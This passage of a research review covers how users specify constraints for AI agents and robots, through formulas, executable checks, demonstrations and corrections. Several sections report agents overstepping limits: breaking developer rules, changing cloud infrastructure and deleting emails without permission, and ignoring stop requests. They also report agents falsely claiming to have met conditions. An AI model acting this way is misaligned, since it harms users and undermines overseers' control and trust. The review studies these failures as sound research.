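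The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out an "always" (G). Without its G, the version for every edit applies only if the agent edits something at the very first step. When reading formulas, about half the students in one class and most of the 11 in the other interpreted U as W. They would think the first formula allows an agent to skip the tests as long as it never commits.

Checking someone else's formula is also hard. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 people, most of whom had no experience with formal methods. The test used signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic that includes numerical limits and time intervals. Each participant saw 30 sets of constraints for a robot team playing capture the flag and decided whether every plan that met the constraints would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could meet them. They were right 45% of the time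 on average, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

Participants were right more than half the time when the constraints were sound, but less than half the time when the constraints allowed a loss. They were almost equally confident in their right and wrong answers. Someone who reviews a safety rule this way is therefore likely to approve a flawed one.

Siu and colleagues also presented some of the constraints as indented English text or as decision trees, and found no significant difference in accuracy. This suggests that much of the difficulty is in working out what the constraints permit, and that an equally complicated rule in English may be just as hard to check. Their constraints were far longer than "tests before commit", with 17 to 49 symbols each. Still, they found 25 papers that claimed temporal logic was easy for people to interpret, and none had tested the claim on anyone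 besides its own authors.

Greenman and colleagues suggest that people might make fewer mistakes if they had to give one run that satisfies a formula and one that breaks it. They did not test this, but it takes little effort, and the table above shows the untested second edit in this way.

### Writing it as an executable check

An executable check is a small program that inspects a command, file or log for violations of a rule. It works even if the agent forgets the rule or disagrees with it. For "tests before commit", the check could run whenever the agent tries to commit, compare the time of the last passing test with the time of the last edit, and block the commit if the edit came later.

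A check can enforce only what a program can measure, so people can end up measuring something that only resembles what they meant. If the check above accepts any passing test, an agent can commit after running one trivial test. A check for the drink rule would need a detector for lids and electronics, and it would misapply the rule whenever the detector was wrong.

ContextCov tries to combine the convenience of ordinary language with the firmness of checks. The user writes an instruction file such as AGENTS.md, and the system converts it in four steps:

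1. It splits the file into separate rules and records the headings above each one, so "Use pytest" keeps its link to the backend.
2. A language model rewrites each rule as a full sentence that makes sense without the rest of the file.
3. A language model sorts the rules by what they restrict: commands, the text of the code, or the structure of the program. It separates structural rules that a program can verify from those that need judgement.
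4. A coding agent writes a check for each rule that a program can verify. For rules that need judgement, it writes guidance for a language model that will review the code.

While the agent works, small wrapper programs intercept its commands. If a file forbids "npm run compile" and the agent tries it, the wrapper blocks the command and shows the agent the rule and a suggested alternative. Other checks search the code for forbidden patterns or map the dependencies between parts of the program. Rules that need judgement, such as not using another component's storage, produce only warnings.

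Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 bug-fixing tasks from 12 software projects. The projects had no suitable instruction files, so a language model wrote them from existing documentation and settings, and ContextCov derived 788 checks. The agent, running GPT-5.2, did every task in three set-ups. It had the instruction file in all three, and in two it also got up to five rounds of feedback, from another language model in one and from the checks in the other.

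| Feedback | Final code with no violations | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| From a language model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| From ContextCov's checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

Enforcement did not stop the agent from solving tasks, and seems to have helped a little. The compliance figures need more care, because they come from ContextCov's own checks, which had also given feedback to the agent in the third set-up. When Sharma used the language-model critic to grade the final code, it passed 30.1% of the ContextCov results and 29.2% of the results without feedback. The two measures differ so widely that the gain from 67.0% to 88.3% is best read as better compliance with the checks, and its value depends on their quality.

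Human annotators examined 384 violations that the checks had found in the projects' existing code and agreed with 82.81% of them, so about one in six was a false alarm. These figures do not include violations the checks missed.

Some false alarms are deliberate. When a rule is ambiguous, ContextCov applies the strict reading, so "Use pnpm" blocks npm, yarn and bun everywhere. This overgeneralises the rule but misses fewer breaches. Sharma argues that a developer can override a false alarm, while a breach that nobody notices stays in the code. That is persuasive when a developer is around, but an agent working overnight may be stuck. Sharma suggests that a blocked agent could propose a clearer rule, but a developer would want to review the change carefully, since the agent would be editing its own constraint.

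### Missing cases, broad rules and broken rules

When a system given a rule does something unwelcome, the cause may be the rule's wording or the system itself. A user might tell a robot, "Do not carry drinks over the laptop." If the robot then drips juice on the console, the rule omitted a case. If it takes a sealed bottle the long way round, the rule was broader than the user meant. If the user instead wrote a rule that fully covered what they meant, and the robot still carries an open glass over the laptop, the robot failed to follow the rule.

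One way to tell these apart is to show the exact wording and the situation to someone who knows nothing else about the user. If that person would have done what the robot did, the wording needs work. If not, further rewriting may help little and could make matters worse, because Sharma lists overloaded context among the reasons agents break clear instructions.

ContextCov addresses only rule violations. It cannot add a case that the rule's author left out, and it can turn a broad rule into a broad prohibition.

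### How often coding agents break clear rules

The largest body of evidence on broken rules comes from everyday use of coding agents. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. They looked for episodes of misalignment, defined as breakdowns that became visible when the developer corrected the agent or objected. A language model extracted candidate episodes, and a second pass discarded those that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118. Two human annotators judged 93% of a sample to be genuine.

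The most common type was violating an explicit constraint from the developer, which agents did in 38.33% of the episodes. Agents kept asking for confirmation after a developer told them not to, or marked tasks as done without the required approval. One agent, asked for a minimal change to let a database column hold empty values, expanded it into a full migration. In more serious cases, agents changed cloud infrastructure without permission and put user data at risk.

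Tang and colleagues attributed 73.68% of these violations to the agent failing to follow an instruction it had clearly received. They attributed another 4.91% to the agent's defaults overriding the instruction, as when a developer asked for minimal code and the agent added handling for cases that could not arise. The split between causes is less certain than the count of violations, because the model that assigned causes matched the human experts' labels only 72% of the time. "Failure to follow" was also the default category for violations of clear instructions that fit no other cause.

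Missing cases also show up elsewhere in the data. The agent misread what the developer wanted in 26.95% of episodes, and in 44.10% of those the request had left a consequential gap. One developer asked for pagination, meaning numbered pages, and got a page that loaded more items as the user scrolled. The study has no category for rules that agents applied too widely, and developers may also be slow to notice when an agent avoids something acceptable.

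Between February 2025 and April 2026, the overall rate of misalignment per developer message fell, but the share of misalignment episodes that involved constraint violations rose. The share that involved coding mistakes fell. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than adherence to constraints, because tests can easily measure whether code works. Since the overall rate fell, the rising share does not mean that agents broke more rules than before, only that constraint violations declined more slowly than other problems.

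Constraint violations made up 49.49% of episodes when developers used agents from the command line and 32.26% when they used them inside a code editor. But editor sessions had more episodes per message (0.132 against 0.051), so there were roughly 0.04 violations per message in editors and 0.025 on the command line. These two rates are hard to compare because command-line users tend to delegate larger pieces of work in each message.

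All these figures cover only episodes in which a developer objected in writing, so they omit breaches that developers never noticed or quietly repaired. Tang and colleagues think developers complain more readily about constraint violations than about small bugs, which they just fix, so the true share of violations may be lower than 38.33%. On the other hand, agents sometimes conceal a breach unintentionally. In 27.56% of the episodes with an inaccurate progress report, the agent had also broken a constraint, and it had typically reported meeting a condition that it had not met.

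### Where to put the rule

A coding agent reads instructions from several sources. The application's developers write a system prompt, project maintainers write files such as AGENTS.md, and the user types requests. The agent also reads descriptions of its tools and of its "skills", which are reusable instructions for particular jobs. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) ran a small experiment to see which source agents follow when two sources contain conflicting rules. They used four pairs of conflicting rules, swapped the rules' positions to cancel out any preference for one rule, and made 916 runs with nine older models.

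When rules in different places conflicted, those in system prompts, project files and user requests tied for first, with an average rank of 2.22. Tool descriptions came next at 3.78, and skill descriptions last at 4.56. The user's request comes last in the text the model reads, so it would have ranked first alone if models simply favoured the latest instruction. A rule in a project file therefore seems to carry as much weight as one in the request, and the user has to write it only once. Only six of the nine models showed this exact order, and the experiment doesn't show which place produces the best compliance when rules don't conflict.

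The main part of Harness-IF tests 12 models on 60 longer coding tasks with 256 scored rules. Compliance ranged from 72.1% for StepFun-3.5 to 85.9% for Claude Opus 4.7. Some of that compliance is coincidence, because an agent may follow a rule by doing what it would have done anyway. To estimate this, Huang and colleagues ran tasks without the rules, then used those runs and earlier annotations to identify rules that went against the models' usual behaviour. Every model's compliance was lower on those rules, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points.

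Rules that go against an agent's habits need the most attention from whoever writes them and are the most likely to be broken, while rules that match its habits may only add length. Agents failed 23.8% of the time on rules that demanded an action and 20.8% of the time on rules that forbade or capped something, a much smaller gap than the one Zhu and colleagues found between workflow constraints and limits on code changes. These failure rates are uncertain, because a language model made most of the judgements and replacing it with another changed many of them. The drop in compliance with rules against habit also appeared when programs alone did the scoring.

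### When the limit is only implied

A user often sets a limit by asking for one thing and not another. Someone who asks for advice on which emails to delete has not asked the agent to delete them. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthorizationBench, a benchmark based on 44 documented cases in which agents exceeded what a person had asked for. The cases were expanded into 286 tasks, each with an "authorization contract" that contains the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and a list of actions outside its scope. Agents receive separate verdicts on completion and compliance.

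In one task, the user asks the agent to find the cause of a programming error and to consult a forum. The agent completes the task by reporting the correct fix, but it first exceeds its authority by using the user's account to post a forum reply containing sensitive code. In every task, the test environment leaves the forbidden action technically possible and provides a way to finish without it.

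Across 6,864 runs with four models, agents took an out-of-scope action in 19.2%. The rate was lowest for GPT-5.6 Sol in one set-up (10.5%) and highest for GLM 5.3 (26.6%). It was 19.1% among runs that completed the task, so completing the task did not indicate that an agent had stayed in scope. Giving the models more room to reason barely changed the rate (19.1% against 19.3%). In matched tasks, ordinary pressures led to more breaches (23.5%) than malicious instructions planted in the environment (17.6%).

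Many of the limits were implicit in the request, so the 19.2% figure mixes broken rules with cases that a fuller rule would have covered, and it doesn't measure how often agents break stated rules. The tasks also come from known failures and include pressures that tempt the agent, which probably makes the rate higher than in everyday use. But the figure may also miss some violations, because Zhang and colleagues counted only the out-of-scope actions they had listed for each task.

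Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The difference remained after adjusting for the model, the software around it and the type of task. The study did not assign agents to ask or not to ask, so agents may have asked more often in runs that were safer anyway. The simulated user also answered every question and refused every out-of-scope proposal, which real people do less reliably. Even so, the result somewhat supports ending a rule with an instruction to ask, as the drink rule does.

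### When the rule drops out of context

A system can also break a clear rule because the rule is no longer in its context. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. In Yue's account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the instruction ended "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent began deleting emails in bulk. Yue sent several messages telling it to stop, without effect, and finally ran to the computer to stop it there.

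Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake". Yue had tried the agent on a small test inbox, where the instruction worked, and then ran it on the full one. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* explains that OpenClaw summarizes the older parts of a conversation when it grows too long, a step known as compaction. The large inbox triggered compaction, and the summary left out the instruction to wait for approval.

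That is Yue's own diagnosis, and it may be incomplete. Losing the instruction to wait would not by itself explain why an agent that was asked for suggestions went on to delete things. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and wondered whether one had survived.

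Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.30% of their episodes to lost context, including cases where the agent deleted something the developer had asked it to keep. Some of the apparent failures to follow instructions could also be due to lost context, because a conversation log may not show that the model could no longer read an instruction.

Yue's rule was worded adequately. A short trial could not have exposed the problem, because the test inbox never filled the context. A trial of such a rule has to run long enough to trigger compaction at least once. Keeping the rule outside the conversation is safer still, either in a file that the software reloads after each compaction or in a check that blocks deletion until the user approves. An agent with read-only access to the inbox could not have deleted anything, even if its summary left out the rule.

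## Demonstrating constraints

With a demonstration, the user doesn't have to put the constraint into words. Someone who carries a drink to the desk along R2 follows the constraint about electronics without having to define "open" or "over". But the demonstration shows only a drink being carried across a rug. The robot has to infer that the person chose this route to keep the drink away from a laptop.

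R1 was shorter, so if the robot knows that the user prefers short routes, the choice of a longer one needs an explanation. A ban on R1 would explain it. Researchers call this inverse constraint learning because it reverses the usual planning problem of finding behaviour that fits a goal and some constraints. It starts with the goal and the behaviour and looks for the constraints.

### From inferred rewards to inferred constraints

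Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to 1964, when the engineer Rudolf Kalman asked which objective a given control rule optimises. In 2000, Ng and Russell asked the same question in reinforcement learning, where a system learns to collect as much reward as it can. Much later work inferred only rewards, so it could represent a constraint only as a penalty.

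A penalty and a ban can produce the same behaviour until the situation changes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows this with two paths through a simple map, and the drink example shows it too. Suppose the robot explains the user's choice of R2, the rug route, by a penalty of 1.5 for passing over the laptop. R1 then has a cost of 4 + 1.5 = 5.5, which is more than R2's 5, so the robot copies the user. If a box later blocks the rug, R1 has the lowest remaining cost, because the route past the sofa has a cost of 6. The robot therefore carries the glass over the laptop, whereas it would have gone past the sofa if it had learned a ban.

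Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, tried to infer directly what is forbidden. They assumed that the demonstrator takes the best permitted path, or nearly so, by a measure the robot knows. Any path that scores better and respects the known limits, such as the laws of motion and the start and end points, must then break a constraint that the robot does not know about.

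One example is a grid of 25 squares with a U-shaped forbidden zone. Any set of squares could be forbidden at first, so there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possibilities. Four demonstrations show that the squares they cross are safe, which leaves 256 possibilities. Only 3 remain after ruling out those that would have allowed the demonstrator a more efficient path. More demonstrations can't narrow these down, because no task has a more efficient path that crosses only one of the two squares still in doubt.

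### Ranking constraints by likelihood

When several constraints fit the demonstrations, the robot needs a way to choose among them. Scobee and Sastry rank the constraints by how probable each one makes the demonstrations. Their method takes a model of the environment, a reward for the task and a set of demonstrations. The reward can be generic, such as minus the distance travelled, or the robot can learn it from runs that people made before the constraint existed.

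The method uses the formula of Jeon and colleagues, with trajectories as the options and β folded into the reward. The probability of a trajectory ξ with reward R(ξ) is

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories. A constraint C removes some trajectories from the sum and leaves a smaller total, Z(C). For N independent demonstrations,

P(demonstrations | C) = exp(R(ξ₁)) × … × exp(R(ξ_N)) / Z(C)^N

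if they all keep C, and 0 if any of them breaks it.

The numerator depends only on the reward and the demonstrations, so C can raise the probability only by making Z(C) smaller. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that rules out behaviour with the highest total probability without ruling out any demonstration.

Taken literally, this search has a useless answer, which is to forbid everything that nobody demonstrated. Scobee and Sastry avoid it by adding small constraints one at a time. Each forbids a single state, a single action or a single feature, meaning a measurable property of behaviour such as a cup's height. The algorithm has four steps:

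1. Given the constraints added so far, calculate what share of expected trajectories would break each remaining candidate.
2. Discard every candidate that some demonstration breaks.
3. Pick the candidate that removes the most probability.
4. Calculate how much closer the predicted behaviour would come to the demonstrations. If the gain is no larger than a set threshold, stop. Otherwise add the constraint and go back to step 1.

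Step 4 measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when predicted and observed behaviour match exactly and grows as they diverge. Scobee and Sastry prefer it to the raw probability, which shrinks with each added demonstration even if the fit stays the same.

Picking the best candidate at each step does not always give the best combination, but after i steps the chosen constraints remove at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)^i of the probability that the best set of i constraints would remove. This fraction is 75% for two constraints and about 70% for three, and it never falls below about 63%.

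Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a simulated 9-by-9 grid in which agents travelled from one bottom corner to the other by short paths. From 100 demonstrations it found constraints on states, actions and features, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Agents heading right would hardly ever make that move even if it were allowed, so its absence from the demonstrations was little evidence of a ban.

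They also measured what share of the learned constraints were false. This share rose when they lowered the threshold and fell when they supplied more demonstrations. A threshold of 0.1 gave a reasonable balance. With fewer than 10 demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predictions could match the demonstrations closely even though many of the constraints were false. A good fit to a small set of demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that the right constraints were learned.

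At that threshold, the algorithm also learned from 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. It detected the obstacle but also inferred three constraints that did not exist.

### One trip with a drink, then two

In the drink example, let the reward be minus the length of the route. With no ban, the user takes R1 with probability 0.66, R2 with 0.24, R3 with 0.09 and R4 with 0.01. The table gives the probability of the robot's observations under five hypotheses, first after one trip along R2 and then after a second trip along R3, past the sofa.

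| Hypothesis | One trip, along R2 | Two trips, along R2 and R3 |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Ban on R1 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Ban on R1 and R4 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Ban on R1 and R3 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Ban on R1, R3 and R4 | 1.00 | 0 |

After one trip, the most likely hypothesis is that every route the user did not take is forbidden. This is correct for the laptop but wrong for the sofa and the hall.

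The stopping rule only partly fixes this. With a single demonstration, the divergence is the negative natural logarithm of that demonstration's probability. Banning R1 lowers the divergence by 1.07, then banning R3 lowers it by another 0.30, and then banning R4 by another 0.05. At a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm adds the first two bans and stops, so the robot avoids the sofa for no reason.

The algorithm would have learned better from a more consistent user, whose choice of a longer route is more likely to reflect a ban than chance. If β is 3 instead of 1, the user takes the shorter of two routes far more reliably, and one trip along R2 has probability 0.05 with no ban and 0.95 with a ban on R1. With that ban, only 0.05 of the divergence is left to explain, so the algorithm stops there.

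The trip past the sofa also solves the problem. After it, every hypothesis that bans R3 has a probability of 0, which removes half of the eight sets of bans compatible with the first trip. A ban on R1 and R4 still scores slightly higher than a ban on R1 alone, but adding R4 now lowers the divergence by only 0.04, so the algorithm bans only R1.

This is still a ban on a route, whereas the user's constraint concerns open drinks and electronics. More trips with open drinks cannot reveal that, because they avoid the laptop whether the user is protecting it from drinks or from everything. The robot needs to see the user carry something dry over it:

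| What the user does | What the robot learns |
|---|---|
| Carries a book over the laptop | The constraint does not cover everything |
| Carries a sealed bottle over the laptop | The constraint does not cover all drinks |
| Takes an open drink the long way round a games console | The constraint probably covers more than laptops |

If the user never breaks the constraint, each of the first two trips settles its question, while the last only makes one answer more likely. A user who carries books to the desk will probably settle the first question without meaning to. If dry objects may pass over the laptop, each such trip takes R1 with probability 0.66, so the chance that three in a row avoid it is only about 4%.

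The robot also needs features that can express the constraint. It can learn a constraint on open drinks above electronics only if one of its features represents that combination. Constraints on the order of actions have the same requirement. A coding agent whose features describe only the current action cannot learn "run the tests before you commit", but it could if one of them recorded whether the tests had passed since the last edit.

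### Several tasks, one constraint

A user who only carries drinks to the desk may never have a reason to pass the sofa, but one who also serves guests at the sofa will. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) use demonstrations of different tasks to avoid inferring needless bans. In their example, a kitchen helper should not break the plates, whether the job is to make toast or to wash the dishes.

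They treat learning as a game. On one side are policies, or strategies for acting, with one policy for each task. On the other is a guess at the shared constraint. The robot knows the reward for each task and has demonstrations of it. In each round, it first trains every policy to collect as much reward as possible under the current guess. It then looks for the constraint c that maximises

Σ [J(πₖ, c) − J(Eₖ, c)],

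summed over the tasks k. J(πₖ, c) is the average total cost that the robot's policy runs up under c in a run of task k, and J(Eₖ, c) is the same figure for the demonstrator. The new guess puts a cost on whatever the robot's policies do to gain reward and the demonstrators avoid. The search considers only constraints that the demonstrators keep on average, and it discourages extreme answers.

With a single task, this procedure can have the same fault as the likelihood method and forbid everything the demonstrator left out. Pooling the tasks corrects this fault, because forbidding the sofa helps explain the trips to the desk but conflicts with the trips to serve the guests.

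Kim and colleagues also work out when demonstrations determine the constraint exactly, a property called identifiability. They describe each policy by the share of time it spends on each combination of state and action. The policies exactly at the constraint's limit then form a flat boundary between the safe and the unsafe ones. Just as it takes three points that are not in a line to fix a plane in three dimensions, it takes |S| × |A| demonstrators to fix this boundary in a problem with |S| states and |A| actions. Each demonstrator must be optimal for a different task, and none may be a blend of the others. Each must also be at the constraint's limit and able to earn more reward if the constraint were lifted.

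No household will meet that condition. Scobee and Sastry's grid has 81 squares and 8 moves, so meeting it there would take 648 such demonstrators. Kim and colleagues argue that exact recovery is the wrong goal, because a robot does not need to know whether a place is forbidden if no task would send it there.

They prove a weaker guarantee instead. If the new tasks come from the same mix as the old ones, a robot that has seen enough tasks will be almost as safe as the demonstrators on average. The number of tasks required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, but halving the permitted error quadruples the number of tasks. Because the guarantee covers only the average, the robot could still seriously breach a constraint on an unusual task.

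The experiments used a simulated four-legged robot and demonstrations from policies trained under the true constraint. The method recovered limits on speed and position from a single task, but it had to be given the form of the constraint, such as a linear function of speed. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to the demonstrators' actions, the method no longer recovered the constraint exactly, but the resulting policy was as safe as the demonstrator and collected more reward.

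The multi-task experiment used a maze whose walls the robot could pass through for a penalty. Learning from one route produced walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a separate constraint from each task and then combining the ten, by averaging or by taking the maximum, also failed. Training one constraint on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the maze. The variety of tasks helped only when a single constraint had to account for all of them.

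Another option is to accept this uncertainty and treat all unseen behaviour as unsafe. Kim and colleagues describe a method by Lindner and colleagues that does this by letting the robot only blend the demonstrations it has. The method works without knowledge of the demonstrator's reward, but the robot may do badly on any new task.

### When people know they are teaching

All these methods assume that the demonstrator is simply doing the task, but people who know that someone is watching often behave differently. A cook who is teaching might make a point of washing their hands after touching raw chicken, so that the pupil notices. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives this example and reports two experiments that measured the difference.

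Their model assumes that a teacher picks the demonstration that would best lead an observer to the truth:

P(show ξ | R) ∝ P(R | ξ)^α.

P(R | ξ) is the observer's belief in the reward R after watching ξ, if the observer assumes the demonstrator is simply doing the task. The parameter α sets how strongly the teacher favours informative demonstrations. The model explains why a good teacher of even numbers would offer 2, 18 and 202 instead of 2, 2 and 2. Both sets are correct, but the second suggests that "even" means "two".

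In the first experiment, 60 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Half earned money for reaching the right goal, and the rest earned money if a partner who watched their moves could tell which goal was right. For two of the goals, Ho and colleagues counted how often people took a path that ruled out the alternatives early. People showing the goal to a partner did this in an average of 1.82 of the three trials per goal, compared with 1.05 for people who only had to reach it, even though reaching the goal would have identified it anyway.

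The second experiment is closer to teaching a constraint. Another 60 people crossed a grid on which tiles of three colours were each either safe or cost two points to step on. Those who were doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were showing it wandered over the safe colours to prove that they were safe:

| Average measure | Showing | Doing |
|---|---|---|
| Squares revisited | 1.38 | 0.10 |
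| Variety of coloured tiles (entropy) | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles, after reaching the first one | 0.87 | 0.82 |

The two groups earned about the same number of points. A standard algorithm for inferring rewards, not adapted for learning from teachers, was more accurate when it learned from the people who were demonstrating.

That is encouraging, but the algorithm was inferring penalties for tiles. An algorithm that infers hard constraints from the shortcuts a user passes up may react differently to a deliberate detour. Suppose the user takes the drink through the hall once, along R4, to show that the hall is fine. If the algorithm assumes that people take short routes, this trip is improbable unless something forbids the other three routes, and at a threshold of 0.1 the algorithm would ban them all. If the user walks R2, R3 and R4 once each, the only ban left to consider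 is on R1. Detours therefore work for this kind of learner when the user also shows the ordinary route.

### Letting the learner choose the task

A robot can also choose where each demonstration starts and ends, as in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025). The learner represents the constraint by a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and its uncertainty at every point. It draws several plausible versions of the constraint from this model and, for each one, finds the point on the boundary where the uncertainty is greatest. It then picks a start and a goal on either side, so that a short path between them is likely to touch the boundary there. The demonstrator supplies the path, and the learner uses it to update the model.

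In simulations of a wheeled vehicle, this method classified 99.6% to 100% of sampled points correctly for three obstacles, compared with 94.9% to 99.1% for a baseline that sampled at random. Most points in such a space are easy to classify, so comparing error rates is more informative than comparing accuracy. For a simulated quadcopter, the method misclassified 0.8% of points and the baseline misclassified 5.8%. Qiu and colleagues also ran the method on a physical robot arm, where it made fewer mistakes than the baseline.

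An optimisation program produced the simulated demonstrations, so these results don't show how well people would cope with such requests. In the drink example, the equivalent request would be "please take this book to the desk". That is a natural request, and the robot would learn more from the resulting demonstration than from another ten trips with a glass.

### Mixed goals and no unsafe runs

The likelihood method assumes that the demonstrators' preferences are known and that all demonstrators share them. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions. Its demonstrators share hard constraints but have different preferences, and the runs aren't labeled by demonstrator. The algorithm estimates how likely each run is to have come from each type of demonstrator, updates each type's preferences, and then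 adds constraints that make the full set of runs more probable. It repeats these steps until it has both the preferences and the constraints.

Shah and colleagues tested their algorithm on a grid of 25 squares with two types of agent. One type liked walking on grass, the other liked rocks, and neither could enter water. The mean squared error of the learned constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. Separating the types does not seem to explain the gain. On mixed demonstrations, the error averaged 0.0267 when the algorithm was allowed only one type and 0.0233 when it was allowed two, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. Learning the preferences instead of taking them as given may account for more of the improvement.

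The algorithm still banned some harmless squares that neither type of demonstrator had visited, and about 13% of its bans were false in the version with two types. The user also has to specify the number of types in advance.

Another difficulty is that a robot may have to break a constraint to learn it. Some methods let the robot explore between rounds of learning, and others rely on recordings that include violations. *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) needs neither. Its system first learns from safe demonstrations to predict how actions change the state. It then takes short stretches of a demonstration, alters the actions at random and predicts the results. If an altered version would have earned more reward than the original, including an estimate of later reward, the system treats it as forbidden.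 In the drink example, the robot would simulate cutting the corner over the laptop and infer from the user's detour that it shouldn't do so.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this reasoning is sound when the demonstrator is optimal and the predictions are exact. Any better-scoring alternative must then break the constraint somewhere, since otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it. The proof does not identify the step where this happens. In practice the system raises the average cost it assigns to the whole imagined stretch, which can also raise the cost of harmless moments. The system also uses a condition from optimisation theory, which requires any small change that improves a demonstration to break a constraint.

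In four simulated mazes, the forbidden regions that the system learned overlapped with the true ones by 0.707 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. The main competing method, which also received data that might contain violations, scored 0.425. On five simulated robots, policies trained with the system's constraints committed 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than policies trained with the competing method's constraints, but they earned less reward on three of the five. The system requires the demonstrator's reward as an input, and its predictions become less reliable in situations further from its training data.

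### What demonstrations convey and what they leave out

Demonstrations work best when a constraint concerns how an action is done. A person who guides a robot arm by hand shows how far to tilt a full glass, how firmly to hold it and how long to wait before letting go. In the 2014 study by Sullivan and colleagues, surgeons explained how to perform only 13% of the action steps, so a rule written by an expert would probably lack much of this detail. As a simple example, the system in the experiment by Kim and colleagues inferred a speed limit that nobody had stated.

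The right number can be hard to state when it depends on context. Liu and colleagues give the example of a driver merging onto a motorway. The safe gap between cars depends on speed, traffic and weather, and drivers adjust it without being able to write down a formula. A varied enough set of demonstrations can cover these conditions. The robot also has to record the relevant quantity, since a video, for example, shows path and timing but not grip force.

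A demonstration reveals little about a limit that the person never comes near. If the games console stands in a corner that no short route crosses, no ordinary trip will show that drinks must be kept away from it. Chou and colleagues prove that even when people pass along the edge of a forbidden zone, safe demonstrations can establish with certainty only an outer layer of the zone, no thicker than one step. Any path to the middle crosses that layer first, so the layer alone could explain why the path is forbidden. Knowing only the outer layer is enough for a robot that moves as the demonstrator does, but not for one that can reach the middle another way, such as a drone descending from above.

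A demonstration also doesn't show the user's reasons. The user may avoid R1 because of the laptop, because of a loose floorboard in front of it, or because the rug is pleasant to walk on. The trip looks the same in each case, but the reason determines what the robot should do once someone moves the laptop. If the user just likes the rug, there is no constraint, and a robot that considers only route length will mistake the preference for a ban. A few spoken words along with the demonstration could make the reason clear.

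Demonstrations show an exception only if the person happens to use it. If the user never carries a sealed bottle to the desk, the demonstrations don't show that it may pass over the laptop. Lapses have the opposite effect, because Scobee and Sastry's method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration obeys it. If the user makes a hundred careful trips and once, in a hurry, takes a full glass along R1, the algorithm treats R1 as allowed because of that trip. Scobee and Sastry suggest relaxing this requirement in future work. Until then, someone has to remove the careless trips before the robot learns from the rest.

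## Correcting behaviour that breaks a constraint

A person who corrects a system doesn't have to foresee the problem or perform the task. When a user pushes a robot's arm aside as it turns towards a laptop, the push shows that the planned path was wrong and gives one direction in which to improve it. The robot still has to work out which property of the path was wrong, and much of the research on corrections is about how it can do that.

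### Learning from a push

Most robots that people can touch treat a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the standard method, the arm gives way like a spring and returns to its planned path when the person lets go. If that path passes over a laptop, the user has to keep pushing the arm aside until the trip ends, and push again on the next trip.

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, treat the push as evidence about what the person wants. Their robot gives each feature a weight and plans the path with the best weighted total. When someone pushes the arm, the robot takes three steps:

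1. It estimates the path the person had in mind by bending its own planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, with the start and end fixed.
2. It compares the features of the two paths and changes its weights accordingly.
3. It plans a new path with the new weights and follows it for the rest of the task.

If the weights are costs, so that a higher weight makes the robot avoid a feature more, the second step is

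new weights = old weights + α × (features of the planned path − features of the corrected path).

The rule follows from assuming that the person's path is better than the robot's. The robot looks for weights that make the planned path's cost exceed the corrected path's by as much as possible, subject to a penalty for moving far from its earlier estimate. A larger step size α weakens that penalty.

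Suppose the robot has two features, closeness to the laptop and cup height, both measured from 0 to 1. The weights start at zero and α is 1. The user pushes the arm away from the laptop, and the push happens to lower the cup too.

| | Closeness to laptop | Cup height |
|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Corrected path | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Difference | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| New weights | 0.7 | 0.3 |

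The robot now avoids the laptop, as the user wanted, but it also tends to carry cups low in every room, which the user didn't ask for.

The new weights are soft penalties, so one push may not be enough to change the robot's route. In the drink example, suppose that R1, the route over the laptop, has a closeness of 0.9, R2 has a closeness of 0.2, and the robot picks the route with the lowest total of length plus closeness penalty. After one push, the total is 4 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 4.63 for R1 and 5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 5.14 for R2, so the robot still goes over the laptop. If each push adds another 0.7 to the weight, R1's total is still slightly lower after the second push (5.26 against 5.28), and the robot switches to R2 only after the third. A larger step size would make the robot switch sooner, but would also magnify any accidental lesson about height.

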